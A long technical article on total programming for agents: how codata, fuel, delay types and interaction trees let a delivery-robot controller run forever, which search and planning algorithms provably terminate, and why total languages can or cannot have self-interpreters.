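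All three languages can express the delivery robot, because each has a function called "scan" that updates a stored state with every input, and the robot's state needs to hold only its two destinations and its latest action. None of them can express an agent that searches without limit before replying, because a recursive call must either wait for a later step or work through finite data.

None of the three sets a time limit on a step. Older languages such as Lustre, which engineers use for control software, do set one. But Bahr points out that they do so by disallowing both signals that carry other signals and programs that rearrange their own connections while running.

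### Codata in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Lean

Agda has built-in codata. The programmer declares the observations a structure supports, such as the head and tail of a stream, and defines a value by giving the result of each one. Agda's safe mode allows such definitions with the guardedness rule. Agda also has an experimental option for the later modality.

Rocq also has built-in codata and a guardedness rule. When programmers define codata through constructors, Rocq's original method, simplifying a well-typed expression can produce one that no longer has the right type. Rocq's manual recommends defining codata through observations instead, which avoids the problem.

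Isabelle has offered extensible corecursion since its 2016-1 release, through the "corec" command. Its users also have to trust less code than users of Agda and Rocq, where the productivity checker must be correct for proofs to mean anything. Blanchette and colleagues note a history of critical bugs in such checkers. Isabelle instead translates each corecursive definition into an ordinary one and proves the original equations as theorems, so a bug in the tool may make a definition fail but can't make the logic inconsistent.

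Lean has the weakest support of the four. Its kernel has no codata types. In 2025 its developers added coinductive predicates, which can express properties that continue endlessly but don't provide endless data. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, represents a stream as a function from positions to elements.

Programmers can still write a total agent in Lean. They choose a type of internal states, a starting state, and a function that takes a state and an observation and returns an action and the next state. For the delivery robot, the state is the pair of destinations, and the function has the same five cases as before. A loop marked `partial` can call this function forever. The function contains no corecursion, so Lean only has to check that it terminates.

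## Does a step budget or a delay type give back what was lost?

Turner saw two obvious disadvantages in total programming. One was that an operating system has to keep running, while every program in a total language must finish. Codata solves that problem. The other was that a total language is "no longer Turing complete", meaning it can't express every computation a computer could carry out. Turner described a choice between security, where every program is known to finish, and universality, where programmers can write every program that finishes but also some that hang. Language designers chose universality at the start of electronic computing, and Turner suggested in 1995 that it might be time to reconsider.

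In *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, McBride calls Turner's concession a "false confession" that advocates of total programming, himself included, are prone to make. In a total language, a function from S to T must always return a T. But a programmer can also write a total function that takes an S and returns something weaker, such as a description of a computation that might not produce a T. McBride argues that every recursive program can be written in a total language this way.

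### Recursion as a tree of requests

McBride separates the definition of a recursive function from the choice of how to run it. Wherever an ordinary definition would call itself, the new definition issues a request and gives a rule for using the response. Here is the Collatz function, which counts the steps from n to 1:

```
collatz n  =  return 0                                      if n is 1
              request (n / 2),  then return response + 1    if n is even
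              request (3n + 1), then return response + 1    otherwise
```

This definition contains no recursion. A request is data containing a number and a function from each possible response to the rest of the computation. Given 27, "collatz" returns a small tree with a request for 82 at the root and one branch for each possible response. It then stops, so a termination checker accepts the definition.

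The same goes for useless definitions such as f(s) = f(s), which becomes "request s, then return the response". Turing machines can also be written this way. Given a machine's current state and tape, the definition returns them if the machine has halted, and otherwise requests the result for the next state and tape.

To get an answer out of such a tree, the programmer must choose how to handle the requests. McBride works through three ways to do this, using fuel, a delay type, or evidence that the recursion ends.

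### Fuel

Fuel is a number that caps how many requests the program may deal with. Each unit pays for replacing one request with the tree that the definition gives for it. When the fuel is gone, the program returns its answer if it has one, and otherwise returns "no answer yet". The recursion counts down on the fuel, so it always ends. Starting from 27, the results are:

| Fuel | Outstanding request | Result |
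|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | no answer yet |
| 1 | 41 | no answer yet |
| 76 | 9,232 | no answer yet |
| 110 | 1 | no answer yet |
| 111 | none | 111 |

With 110 units of fuel, the sequence reaches 1, but the program has no fuel left to look up the answer for 1. With 111 units or more, it returns 111, the number of steps. Extra fuel can turn "no answer yet" into an answer, but never the reverse.

In Agda, the programmer can leave the amount of fuel blank. Agda evaluates as far as it can, the programmer adds one unit of fuel, and evaluation resumes. McBride admits this is a clunky way to keep a program running, but notes that it reproduces the usual experience of waiting for a program that might not finish.

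If the programmer can calculate how much fuel is enough, the program never has to return "no answer yet". The programmer adds a parameter, sets it to an upper bound on the running time, and counts down, which Turner called a "sledge-hammer approach" to satisfying a structural checker. In Euclid's algorithm, gcd(a, b), b falls with every call, so a counter that starts at b can't run out early. For gcd(48, 18), the counter allows 18 recursive calls and the algorithm makes three. The program still needs a line for the case where the counter reaches zero before the algorithm finishes, and the programmer has to prove separately that this line never runs.

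Turner's trick doesn't rescue the Collatz function, because a proven bound on its steps would settle the conjecture.

Ethereum, a blockchain whose many computers all run the same user-written programs, relies on fuel every day. Anyone may submit a program, so the network must prevent any program from hanging it. Each instruction therefore has a price in "gas", and the sender of a transaction sets a gas limit. If the gas runs out, the machine stops and undoes the program's changes, but the sender still pays for the gas used. Ethereum's specification calls the machine "quasi-Turing-complete" because programmers may write any loop, but gas bounds every run.

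A delivery robot can't undo its moves, so if its step budget runs out halfway along a corridor, it is left there. It is safer to apply the budget to choosing an action before the robot moves, and to use a default action such as Wait if the budget runs out.

### The delay type

Fuel has to be chosen in advance. Capretta (2005), in *General Recursion via Coinductive Types*, avoids this by treating the computation itself as codata. A value of type Delay A has one of two forms:

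- now a, a computation that has finished with the value a
- later d, a computation that has taken one step, with d as the rest

Since the type is codata, a computation can be an endless sequence of `later`s. The definition `never = later never` is legal because the recursive call is inside a constructor. In McBride's translation, each request becomes one `later`, so the Collatz function applied to 27 gives 111 `later`s followed by `now 111`.

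Capretta explains why a simpler type, whose values are either an A or a special marker for "runs forever", wouldn't work. A program can always check which of the two it has been given, so to write the Collatz function with the simpler type, we would need a way to decide whether a sequence ever reaches 1. With the delay type, a program can only look one step further ahead. Capretta's type theory can't prove that every delayed computation either returns a value or runs forever. It can prove that a computation with no value runs forever, which is weaker because it gives no method for finding out which case applies.

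Capretta showed that the delay type can express every computable partial function on the natural numbers. The important ingredient is unbounded search, which looks for the smallest number that passes a test. The program tries 0, then 1, then 2, and adds a "later" after each failure. A programmer can use the same method to write the planner that tries longer and longer plans, even if no plan works.

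Fuel and delay are easy to convert into each other. A total function can run a delayed computation for n steps and return the result if there is one. In the other direction, a program can retry a fuelled computation with 0 units, then 1, then 2, with a "later" between attempts. But a budget that is enough for each part of a computation may be too small for the whole. In McBride's example, two computations that each need one step succeed separately with a budget of 1, but fail with that budget when joined into a single computation. An agent that gives each subtask its own budget can therefore succeed where an agent with the same budget for the whole task fails.

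A delayed computation hands control back after every step, so whoever is running it can stop it there. "We have at least promised to obey control-C!" McBride writes, referring to the keystroke that interrupts a program.

### Evidence that the recursion ends

Ana Bove and Capretta had earlier found a method that keeps a function's original return type but adds an extra input, which is evidence that the recursion ends on the given argument. They derive the type of this evidence from the function's recursive definition. For the Collatz function, the evidence for 1 is given directly, and the evidence for any other number is built from evidence for the next number in its sequence. The evidence for 27 is a chain with 112 links, one for each number in the sequence from 27 to 1.

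The function then takes a number and its evidence. Each recursive call passes on a chain with one link fewer, so this is ordinary structural recursion. McBride showed how to generate the evidence type automatically from any tree of requests. The evidence isn't needed at run time, so a compiler can remove it and produce the same code as for the plain recursive definition.

To drop the extra input, the programmer must prove that the function terminates on every number. This is easy for Euclid's algorithm, but for the Collatz function it means proving the Collatz conjecture. The Bove–Capretta method produces the exact statement to be proved but leaves the proof to the programmer.

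Capretta considers the need for evidence a drawback, because nobody can apply the function to a number without first proving that it will finish there. A function that returns a delayed result accepts any number without such a proof, but the difficulty comes later, when another part of the program needs the result.

### Adding actions

A delayed computation can't interact with its environment. *Interaction Trees* (Xia, Zakowski and colleagues, 2019) adds this ability with a Rocq library that represents a program as a possibly infinite tree. Each node returns a value, takes a silent step, or performs an event, such as reading a number. An event node has a branch for every response the environment might give. A tree with no events is a delayed computation.

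Three of their examples show what the type allows:

| Program | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| echo | reads a number, writes it out, and repeats forever |
| kill9 | reads numbers until it receives a 9, then stops |
| spin | takes silent steps forever |

The library also treats recursive calls as events, following McBride, and supplies a function that handles them. A user can define Ackermann's function without showing that it terminates.

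To run a tree, Rocq translates it into OCaml, a conventional language, where a short hand-written loop goes through the tree, skipping silent steps and carrying out events. Xia and colleagues report using this setup to run an interpreter for the intermediate code of LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. Everything except the outermost loop was generated from Rocq. They also model web servers as interaction trees and can use the models to test real servers such as Apache. In addition, they proved a small compiler correct, including for source programs that never halt.

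In *Modular Denotational Semantics for Effects with Guarded Interaction Trees*, Frumin, Timany and Birkedal (2023) list a language for robotics among the later applications of interaction trees. They also note that an event in an interaction tree can't easily carry another interaction tree. This makes it awkward to model an agent that sends a program to another agent or stores one for later use. Their own version puts each nested tree behind a later modality, which makes the circular type legal.

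The delivery robot's type, Agent, requires an action in reply to every observation. An interaction tree may instead take silent steps forever, as "spin" does, and the OCaml loop would follow it without ever reaching an event. Hancock and Setzer's interactive programs have no silent steps, so they can't stall like this, but Xia and colleagues point out that they can't express general recursion. For a robot that must stay responsive, it is better to keep Agent as the outer type and put any delayed computation inside it.

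### The missing function

No total function can turn every delayed computation into its value. For example, an empty type has no values, but "never", the computation that runs forever, is a valid delayed computation of that type. Given "never", the function would have to return a value that doesn't exist. In a proof language, that value would be a proof of a false statement.

Suppose we ask for less. Let "force" be a total function from delayed numbers to numbers that must be right whenever the computation finishes, but may return any number at all when it doesn't. This is still impossible. Using the delay type, we can write run(p, x), a delayed computation that runs an ordinary program p on the input x. Now define

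q(p) = force(run(p, p)) + 1

Since "force" always returns a number, q finishes on every input. We can also apply q to its own text, because q is a program. The computation run(q, q) finishes with the value q(q), so "force" must return q(q). The definition of q then gives q(q) = q(q) + 1, which is false. So "force" cannot exist in any programming language, total or not.

It also rules out a formula for choosing fuel. If a total function could give us enough fuel for every computation that finishes, we could build "force" by running the computation with that much fuel and returning 0 if no answer appeared. So when a run ends with "no answer yet", no calculation can always determine whether more fuel would produce an answer. The Collatz function gives this result for 27 with 110 units of fuel and would finish with 111, while f(s) = f(s) gives it with any amount.

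Turner and McBride make claims about different kinds of function. Turner's claim is about functions from numbers to numbers, and it is a theorem that every total language lacks some of the computable ones. McBride's is about functions from numbers to delayed numbers, together with a system outside the language that keeps running the next step. McBride acknowledges that a "pedant" could still call the language Turing-incomplete, since the outside system does the unbounded running, but gives the objection little weight. On this view, total and partial languages can do the same things, and "the difference is in what you can promise".

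For an agent, McBride's position is the more useful one. The outside system is already there, in the form of the runtime's loop.

### Searching while acting

An agent can use that same loop to run an unbounded search. Suppose the delivery robot should look for a policy that also serves a second customer, and nobody knows whether one exists. The search has type Delay Agent, since its result, if there is one, is a new agent. In the meantime the robot follows a backup policy:

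```
deliberate (now plan)    backup cell  =  plan cell
deliberate (later rest)  backup cell  =  (action, deliberate rest next)

where (action, next) = backup cell
```

When an observation arrives, "deliberate" checks whether the search has finished. If it has, the new plan chooses this action and all later ones. If not, the backup chooses the action, and the search advances by one tick. The recursive call is inside the returned pair, so the definition passes the guardedness rule without any proof about the search.

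If the search takes 111 ticks, as it does for the Collatz function starting from 27, the original delivery policy chooses the first 111 actions, just over five round trips, and the new plan chooses action 112. If the search never ends, the robot keeps making its old deliveries forever. One tick per action is slow, but the programmer can run a thousand or a million per action instead, because any fixed number of ticks is a terminating computation.

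"Deliberate" can turn a delayed agent into an agent because an agent can act before the search is over. No function can do the same for a delayed number, because it would have no number to return until the search ended.

The new plan has to allow for whatever happens during the search. A fixed list of moves from the depot would be useless if the robot is across the building when the list arrives, perhaps carrying a parcel. The search returns an agent, which helps because an agent chooses each action from the current observation, but the search must still look for one that works from any state the backup might leave behind.

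A programmer could also write the search and the deliveries as separate threads. *Choice Trees* (Chappe, He and colleagues, 2022) extends interaction trees with nodes for choices made inside a program, and uses them to model threads that run until they yield. The robot's search could yield after each tick. But the threads would also need a fair scheduler, because one that always picked the search would stop the deliveries. "Deliberate" avoids this problem by pairing every tick of the search with an action.

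If the robot has nothing useful to do while it searches, its backup can be the idle agent, which always returns Wait. From the outside, this looks much like a program that has blocked, but the robot still reads every observation. A programmer could add a stop button to the observations and have "deliberate" abandon the search when someone presses it.

This works only if the interface has an acceptable action for an agent that hasn't finished computing. Suppose a customer's system queries whether any route to a certain address exists, and permits only the replies "yes" and "no". The robot can't reply Wait, and a default answer might be wrong. To let the search run until it finds the true answer, the programmer must prove that it ends. This is easy on a known 10 by 10 grid, because the robot can check each of the 100 cells once. For a search with no such proof, the programmer has to add "don't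 know yet" to the permitted replies.

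## Which search and planning algorithms pass a termination checker?

Most standard search and planning algorithms pass a termination checker, some as textbooks print them and others once the programmer adds a limit. Each needs a quantity that runs out, and the easiest to find is the number of states the search has not yet visited.

Suppose some doors in the delivery robot's building are locked and the robot has a map of them. It can find a shortest route with breadth-first search, which looks at all cells one move from the start, then all cells two moves away, and so on. The program takes cells from a queue and expands each one by adding its unvisited neighbours to the queue and marking them as visited. Each expansion either reduces the number of unvisited cells or, if it finds no new ones, shortens the queue. This is lexicographic descent, as in Ackermann's function, so the search ends.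 Each cell enters the queue at most once, so the robot expands at most 100 cells. If the queue empties before the search reaches the goal, no route exists.

Without the marks, a search could follow the path East, West, East, West forever.

A* search, the standard method for finding a lowest-cost plan, expands the state with the lowest sum of the cost to reach it and a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. The robot can use the number of rows plus columns to the goal as its heuristic. This number never falls by more than one per move, so A* never has to expand a cell twice and the limit of 100 still holds.

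With other heuristics, A* may find a shorter route to a cell it has already expanded and have to expand it again. The number of unvisited cells then stays the same, but the recorded distance to that cell falls, and a whole number can't fall forever. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for an A* program in Lean that re-expands states. If every action counts as one step and there are N possible states, any fuel above N(N + 1) + 1 is enough. For 100 states, that limit is 10,101. It grows like N squared because each of the N states can have its distance lowered at most about N times.

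Planning problems usually describe a state by a list of true-or-false facts. With 31 facts there can be 2³¹ states, which pushes this limit above LeanPlan's default fuel of 2⁶², so for problems with 31 or more facts the theorem doesn't guarantee that the default is enough. But at a billion expansions per second, using up the default would take about 146 years.

All these arguments require a finite number of states. *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans* (Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger, 2026) points out that, even with a perfect heuristic, A* can miss an existing path on an infinite graph.

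### Counting down a depth or a budget

A chess program can't list every position, so it limits how many moves it looks ahead. With n moves left to look ahead, minimax search values a position by trying each legal move, valuing the resulting position with n − 1 moves left, and taking the best value for the player whose turn it is. When n is 0, it applies a scoring formula. This is structural recursion on n. Alpha–beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the result, terminates for the same reason.

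Many chess programs search past the limit while captures are available, so that they don't stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. That extra search also ends, because every capture removes a piece and a game can have at most 30 captures.

Iterative deepening, which tries longer and longer plans, runs forever if the goal is unreachable. On the grid, we can fix this by stopping at length 99. A shortest route never visits a cell twice, so it has at most 99 moves, and if no plan up to that length works, no longer plan will. The repaired planner is total, but it may be too slow to be useful. If it keeps no record of visited cells, it could have to try 4⁹⁹ sequences of moves, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹.

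Monte Carlo tree search, which Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used, estimates how good a move is by simulating many possible continuations. The programmer can limit the number of simulations, and the search returns the best move found so far when it reaches that limit. Each simulation must also end. If a simulation moves a robot at random on an open grid until it reaches a given cell, it ends with probability 1, but the robot could still alternate between East and West forever. A termination proof has to cover every sequence of random numbers, so each simulation needs a step limit.

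### Planning when actions can fail

Planners usually model uncertain outcomes with a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state, and a reward, for every state and action. Suppose that each of the robot's moves works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it is. Backward induction finds its best chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of moves. The program starts with no moves left and works upwards:

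| Moves left | At the goal | One cell away | Two cells away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.896 |

Each entry depends only on the row above it. For example, when the robot is two cells away with three moves left, it moves one cell closer with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2, so its chance is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.896.

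Backward induction is structural recursion on the number of moves left, so it suits total languages. *Sequential decision problems, dependent types and generic solutions* (Botta, Jansson and Ionescu, 2016) presents a single program that handles any sequential decision problem of this kind, even if the available states and actions change from step to step, and a machine-checkable proof that the program is correct. In that proof, a policy's value is the one the algorithm itself computes. *On the correctness of monadic backward induction* (Brede and Botta, 2020) proves that this value agrees with the total reward measured over all possible courses of events, provided that the way of combining uncertain rewards meets certain conditions, which ordinary expected values do.

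An agent that runs indefinitely has no last move to count back from. Planners often deal with this by discounting later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward counts 0.9 times as much for each step it is delayed, so even an endless sequence of rewards has a finite total.

Policy iteration solves such problems by improving a complete policy, which here means one fixed action for each cell. Each round computes the policy's exact value and then switches to a better action wherever there is one. The program stops when nothing changes. Every round before that produces a strictly better policy, so the number of policies better than the current one falls each time and can serve as a measure. With six actions and 100 cells there are 6¹⁰⁰ policies, about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷, but this measure is a very poor guide to the running time, which is usually a handful of rounds.

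The argument requires exact arithmetic, because rounding errors could make two nearly equal policies each look better than the other. It also fails if the program only approximates a policy's value, as it must when the number of states is enormous. For example, a network of n computers, each either working or not, has 2ⁿ states. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024), in *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, used Isabelle to verify a method for such problems. Their program stops early if its error is small enough or its approximation stops changing, and otherwise stops at an iteration limit.

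### How many sweeps does value iteration need?

Value iteration starts with an estimate of each state's value, such as zero, and repeatedly sweeps through all the states to update the estimates. At each state, it scores every action by adding the immediate reward to 0.9 times the average estimate for the next state, and the highest score becomes the state's new estimate. The estimates approach the true values but generally never reach them, so a program that continues until they are exact would run forever.

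We can calculate in advance how many sweeps are enough. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, every reward is at most 1 in absolute value, and we want every estimate to be within 0.01 of the true value.

1. A sweep leaves the true values unchanged, because they already equal the best result of one action followed by the true values of the next states.
2. A sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by at most 0.9. The immediate rewards are the same whether we use estimates or true values, and any error in the next state's value counts only 0.9 times. Averaging over outcomes and choosing the best action can't make the largest error bigger.
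3. No true value is larger in size than 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Since the estimates start at zero, the largest error is at most 10 at first and at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ after n sweeps.
4. This is at most 0.01 once n reaches ln(1000) / ln(1/0.9), which is about 65.6.

So 66 sweeps are enough. A loop that counts to 66 passes any termination checker, and the programmer needs the argument above only to show that the answer is accurate.

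Textbook programs instead stop when a sweep changes the estimates very little. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, verified such a rule in Isabelle. For a discount factor λ and a permitted error ε, their program stops when every change is smaller than ε(1 − λ)/(2λ). The policy it returns is then within ε of the best possible. In our example the threshold is about 0.00056. The first sweep changes no estimate by more than 1, and the largest change shrinks by a factor of at least 0.9 each time, so the program stops by sweep 73. It needs more than 66 sweeps because the rule guarantees the quality of the policy as well as the accuracy of the estimates. To accept this loop, a checker needs the proof that the changes shrink.

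A proof that an algorithm converges does not show that it terminates. In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) proved in Coq that value iteration and policy iteration converge to the best policy in the limit, but no program can finish computing an infinite sequence. They therefore also proved that n sweeps from zero give the exact best value for a process that lasts n steps. Value iteration with a fixed number of sweeps is thus the same as backward induction. Our 66 sweeps solve the 66-step problem exactly, and the rewards after step 66 are worth less than 0.01 in total.

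Without discounting, value iteration can give a badly wrong answer if it stops as soon as its estimates change only slightly. Suppose the robot is trying to open a jammed door, and each attempt works with probability 0.0001. If it never stops trying, it gets through with probability 1. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0, and the first sweep raises it only to 0.0001. A program that stops when the change is below 0.001 would stop there and return 0.0001 as the probability that the robot ever gets through.

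Interval iteration avoids this by computing a lower and an upper bound on the probability. For the door, the upper bound stays at 1 while the lower bound rises slowly, and the two come within 0.001 of each other after about 69,000 sweeps. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, proved that the bounds always converge with exact arithmetic, once the program has simplified certain loops in the Markov decision process. The bounds may not converge with the rounded arithmetic that computers normally use, so their program also stops after a set maximum number of sweeps. The bounds are correct whenever it stops, because every calculation rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up.

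On 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states, the verified program was about as fast as unverified ones and never reached its limit of ten million sweeps. Kohlen and colleagues also report that an unverified implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards, a related problem, fails to converge on some inputs.

### What machine-checked planners can do

Exact arithmetic is expensive. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz tested their 2022 programs on 47 problems from a planning competition, with a limit of four hours each. The totals for value iteration were:

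| Program | Problems solved | Guaranteed accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified algorithm, exact fractions | 24 | yes |
| Verified algorithm, rounded arithmetic | 41 | no |
| Unverified solver, then one exact verified sweep | 40 | yes |
| PRISM, an established unverified tool | 35 | no |

The combination in the third row works because checking an answer takes much less computation than finding it. The fast solver does the sweeps, and the verified program confirms with a single exact sweep that the result is good enough. An agent written entirely in a total language could do the same by giving the solver fuel, without proving that the solver ever succeeds.

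*Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2020) uses a similar division for classical planning, where each action's outcome is certain. Its planner turns the question of whether a plan of a given length exists into a logical formula and passes it to an unverified solver. A verified program then checks the solver's plan, or its proof that no such plan exists. The verified planner exposed a bug in Madagascar, an established planner, which sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a given length existed.

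Checkers also take less work to verify. A table in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) lists about 17,500 lines of formal definitions and proofs for this SAT-based planner and about 3,000 for a verified checker of classical plans.

Two planners from 2026 show how much the design of a verified program affects its speed. Behnke and colleagues used Lean to give the first fully formalised proof that A* finds an optimal path, and built a working planner on it. They designed the program to make the proofs easy, so whenever it expands a state, it checks every other state to find the neighbours. One problem with 14 true-or-false facts took 18 minutes without a heuristic and 24 minutes with one, and the planner ran out of memory for recursive calls on both test problems with 18 facts.

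LeanPlan is also written in Lean, but its search is nearly as good as that of Scorpion, a leading unverified planner. Without useful heuristics, LeanPlan solved 162 of 1,170 test problems and Scorpion solved 166. LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long on the competition problems that both solved.

With heuristics, LeanPlan solved 348 problems to Scorpion's 272. For each of 13 kinds of problem, a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a heuristic and proved that it never overestimates the remaining cost. A* needs this property to guarantee a lowest-cost plan. In a problem about a lift, for instance, the heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger on board, and one for each other floor the lift must visit. Each heuristic took 70 minutes and cost $17.30 to produce, on average. LeanPlan's proofs cover the plans it finds but don't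 certify that a problem has no solution.

Some problems need no search. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, had the same language model write Lean programs that each produce a plan for every problem of one kind. In one example, a man must walk along a path to a gate and tighten the loose nuts there, using a new spanner for each. The strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way and then tighten the nuts one by one. This ends because the path and the list of nuts are finite. For 12 of 13 kinds of problem, the model also proved that its program solves every case that meets the stated conditions.

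### Searching infinitely many sequences

A program can sometimes search an infinite set completely. Escardó (2008), in *Exhaustible sets in higher-type computation*, studies sets for which a program can take any yes-or-no test that always gives an answer, and determine whether every member passes. No program can do this for the natural numbers, because it could then solve the halting problem by checking whether program p is still running after n steps for every n. But a program can search the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, even though that set is far larger.

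The reason is that a test that always answers can read only finitely many digits of any one sequence. Draw a tree of the digits the test reads, with one branch for 0 and one for 1 each time. If this tree were infinite, it would have to contain an endless branch, by a result called König's lemma. Given the digits along that branch, the test would go on reading forever, which contradicts the assumption that it always answers. So the tree is finite, and there is some number d such that the test never reads past the first d digits. (The endless branch might be a sequence that no program can produce, so the test must answer on those sequences too.)

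An algorithm due to Ulrich Berger finds a sequence that passes a test p, if there is one:

```
find p  =  0 :: find (p after 0)    if 0 :: find (p after 0) passes p
           1 :: find (p after 1)    otherwise
```

Here "p after 0" is the test that puts a 0 in front of a sequence and then applies p. The program computes digits only when a test reads them. If p reads at most the first d digits, "p after 0" reads at most the first d − 1 digits of its own input. Once d reaches 0, the test reads no digits, so the computer never evaluates the next "find" and the search ends. We can check whether any sequence passes by applying p to the result, and whether all sequences pass by searching for one that fails.

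The measure is d, but the program never calculates it, and it can't be read from the text of the definition. A structural checker rejects the definition because "p after 0" is not a part of p. To satisfy the checker, a programmer can supply d along with the test and have the program try all 2ᵈ possible beginnings, or write the test as a finite decision tree, which the program can search by structural recursion.

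A robot could use such a search to check whether there is an endless sequence of left and right turns that passes a test. The test must return a result after finitely many turns, so the robot can't use "never hits a wall" as the test unless it has some other way to decide that.

### Problems that no total solver decides

For some problems, no program in any language returns a correct yes or no in every case. A total solver must give up on some cases, while a solver written in Python may either give up or run forever.

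Proof search is the oldest example. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide whether an arbitrary statement of first-order logic is provable. A program can go through all possible proofs in order of length and will find one if it exists, but otherwise it may never stop. A prover that must always terminate needs a limit on proof length, and if it finds no proof within that limit, a longer one might still exist.

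Planning becomes undecidable when a state can contain numbers of any size. Marvin Minsky showed that a machine with only two counters can carry out any computation if it can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test whether a counter is zero. Suppose the robot has two storerooms of unlimited size and uses the number of parcels in each as a counter. We can write one action for each of the machine's instructions, add a fact that records which instruction comes next, and make the goal "the machine has stopped". A plan then exists exactly when the machine halts, so a planner that always answered correctly would solve the halting problem. If each storeroom holds at most 1,000 parcels and the machine has 20 instructions, there are only about 20 million states, and breadth-first search is total again.

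Hidden information has a similar effect even when the number of states is finite. Suppose that the robot's position sensor has failed and its moves have random outcomes, so it must commit to a sequence of actions without seeing their results. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) cites a 1999 result by Omid Madani and colleagues that such planning is undecidable, because nobody can bound the length of the plan in advance. The more general problem, in which the agent receives partial information as it goes, is also undecidable if the agent plans over an unlimited time without discounting.

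With a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many plans to compare, so the problem is decidable. Discounting also helps if an approximate answer will do. With the numbers used for value iteration, a total planner can ignore everything after step 66 and lose less than 0.01. But with six actions, there are about 2 × 10⁵¹ sequences of that length, so trying them all would take far too long.

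## Can a total agent run arbitrary programs, including its own?

So far the delivery robot has run only programs that its programmer wrote, but it might also have to run programs that arrive as data. For example, another robot could send its controller as a text file so that the delivery robot can work out which corridor the other will take. The delivery robot then needs an evaluator, a program that takes another program's code and an input and returns what that program would return. Python has one built in. An evaluator written in the same language it evaluates is called a self-interpreter. Turner, quoted in Verkleij's *A Study In Meta* (2021), listed the self-interpreter among the terminating programs that no total language can express.

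### The diagonal argument

Suppose that a total language does have an evaluator u for its functions from numbers to numbers. A text file is just a long number, so u can take two numbers: u(c, x) is the result of running the program with code c on the input x. We can then reuse the trick that ruled out "force", the function for extracting a number from any delayed computation, and write

p(x) = u(x, x) + 1

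This leads to a contradiction in four steps.

1. p only calls u and adds one, so it is a program of the language and has a code. McBride (2003), in the mailing-list message *on termination*, supposes that this code is 666.
2. Since u is correct, u(666, x) = p(x) for every x. In particular, u(666, 666) = p(666).
3. By the definition of p, p(666) = u(666, 666) + 1.
4. Therefore p(666) = p(666) + 1. Every program in the language terminates, so p(666) is a number, and no number equals itself plus one.

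The same definition causes no contradiction in Python, because running p on its own code never returns a number. The run starts the evaluator on p, which starts the evaluator on p again, and so on forever.

The argument uses five assumptions:

- u returns a number for every c and x. (If c is not a valid program, u can return 0.)
- u belongs to the same language as the programs it evaluates.
- u is correct for every program from numbers to numbers, including programs that call u.
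- Codes are numbers, so a program can receive its own code as input.
- The language lets a program use an input twice and add one to a result.

The argument doesn't assume that the language can compute a program's code. Ding and Zhang (2024) point out in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* that the coding need not even be computable.

The second assumption can be dropped, because u is computable and a different language can express it. The halting problem can't be avoided this way, because no language can express a halting tester for Python. For a total language, as McBride notes, the halting problem is trivial because every program halts.

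The fourth assumption is the one that researchers have argued about since 2016.

### A self-interpreter for F-omega

*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for F-omega, a small total language in which functions can take types as inputs and types can be computed from other types. Most researchers had assumed that F-omega had no self-interpreter because all its programs terminate.

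Brown and Palsberg use typed codes instead of numbers. The code of a program of type A has the type Exp A, so programs of different types have codes of different types. The interpreter, "unquote", turns a value of type Exp A back into a program of type A. They set two conditions to rule out trivial codes. A code must already be fully evaluated, which stops a program from serving as its own code. Different programs must also have different codes, which rules out using a program's result as its code, because 3 + 5 and 8 would then share one.

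Érdi (2015), in slides on *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, walks through the simpler of their two constructions. Wherever the program applies a function, the code first passes that function to an unknown marker m. If we treat "add" as a basic operation, the code of add(3)(5) is

code(m) = m(m(add)(3))(5)

The computer can't simplify this any further because m is still an unspecified function. Unquote replaces m with the function that returns its input unchanged, leaving add(3)(5), which evaluates to 8.

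The diagonal argument fails here because of the types. In u(x, x), x must be both the code of a function and an input that function accepts. If the function takes an A and returns a B, its code has type Exp (A → B), but x must also have type A, so the two types would have to be the same. F-omega does let some functions take themselves as input, but Brown and Palsberg showed that its type checker still rejects the diagonal program, which removes the objection to a self-interpreter.

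The marker code supports only one operation, unquoting. Brown and Palsberg's main construction supports several, because it gives a separate marker to each of the four ways of building a program in F-omega: defining or applying a function that takes a value, and defining or applying one that takes a type. The reader of the code chooses what the markers do. Markers that add up numbers give the program's size, and other choices recover the program or check whether it is fully evaluated. So an F-omega agent could inspect a program encoded this way as well as run it.

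### Codes that already contain the answer

Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, showed that practically any total language with numbers and pairs, even System T, has a self-interpreter under the same definition. He encodes each program as a pair of the program's number and its value. The code of 3 + 5 is the number for the text "3 + 5" together with 8, and the interpreter returns the second half. The first half only ensures that different programs have different codes.

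Bauer admitted that he had "abused" the definition and asked for a better one. András Kovács commented that nothing inside such a pair shows that its two halves belong together. An agent would gain nothing from such codes, because whoever prepared them must already have run the program.

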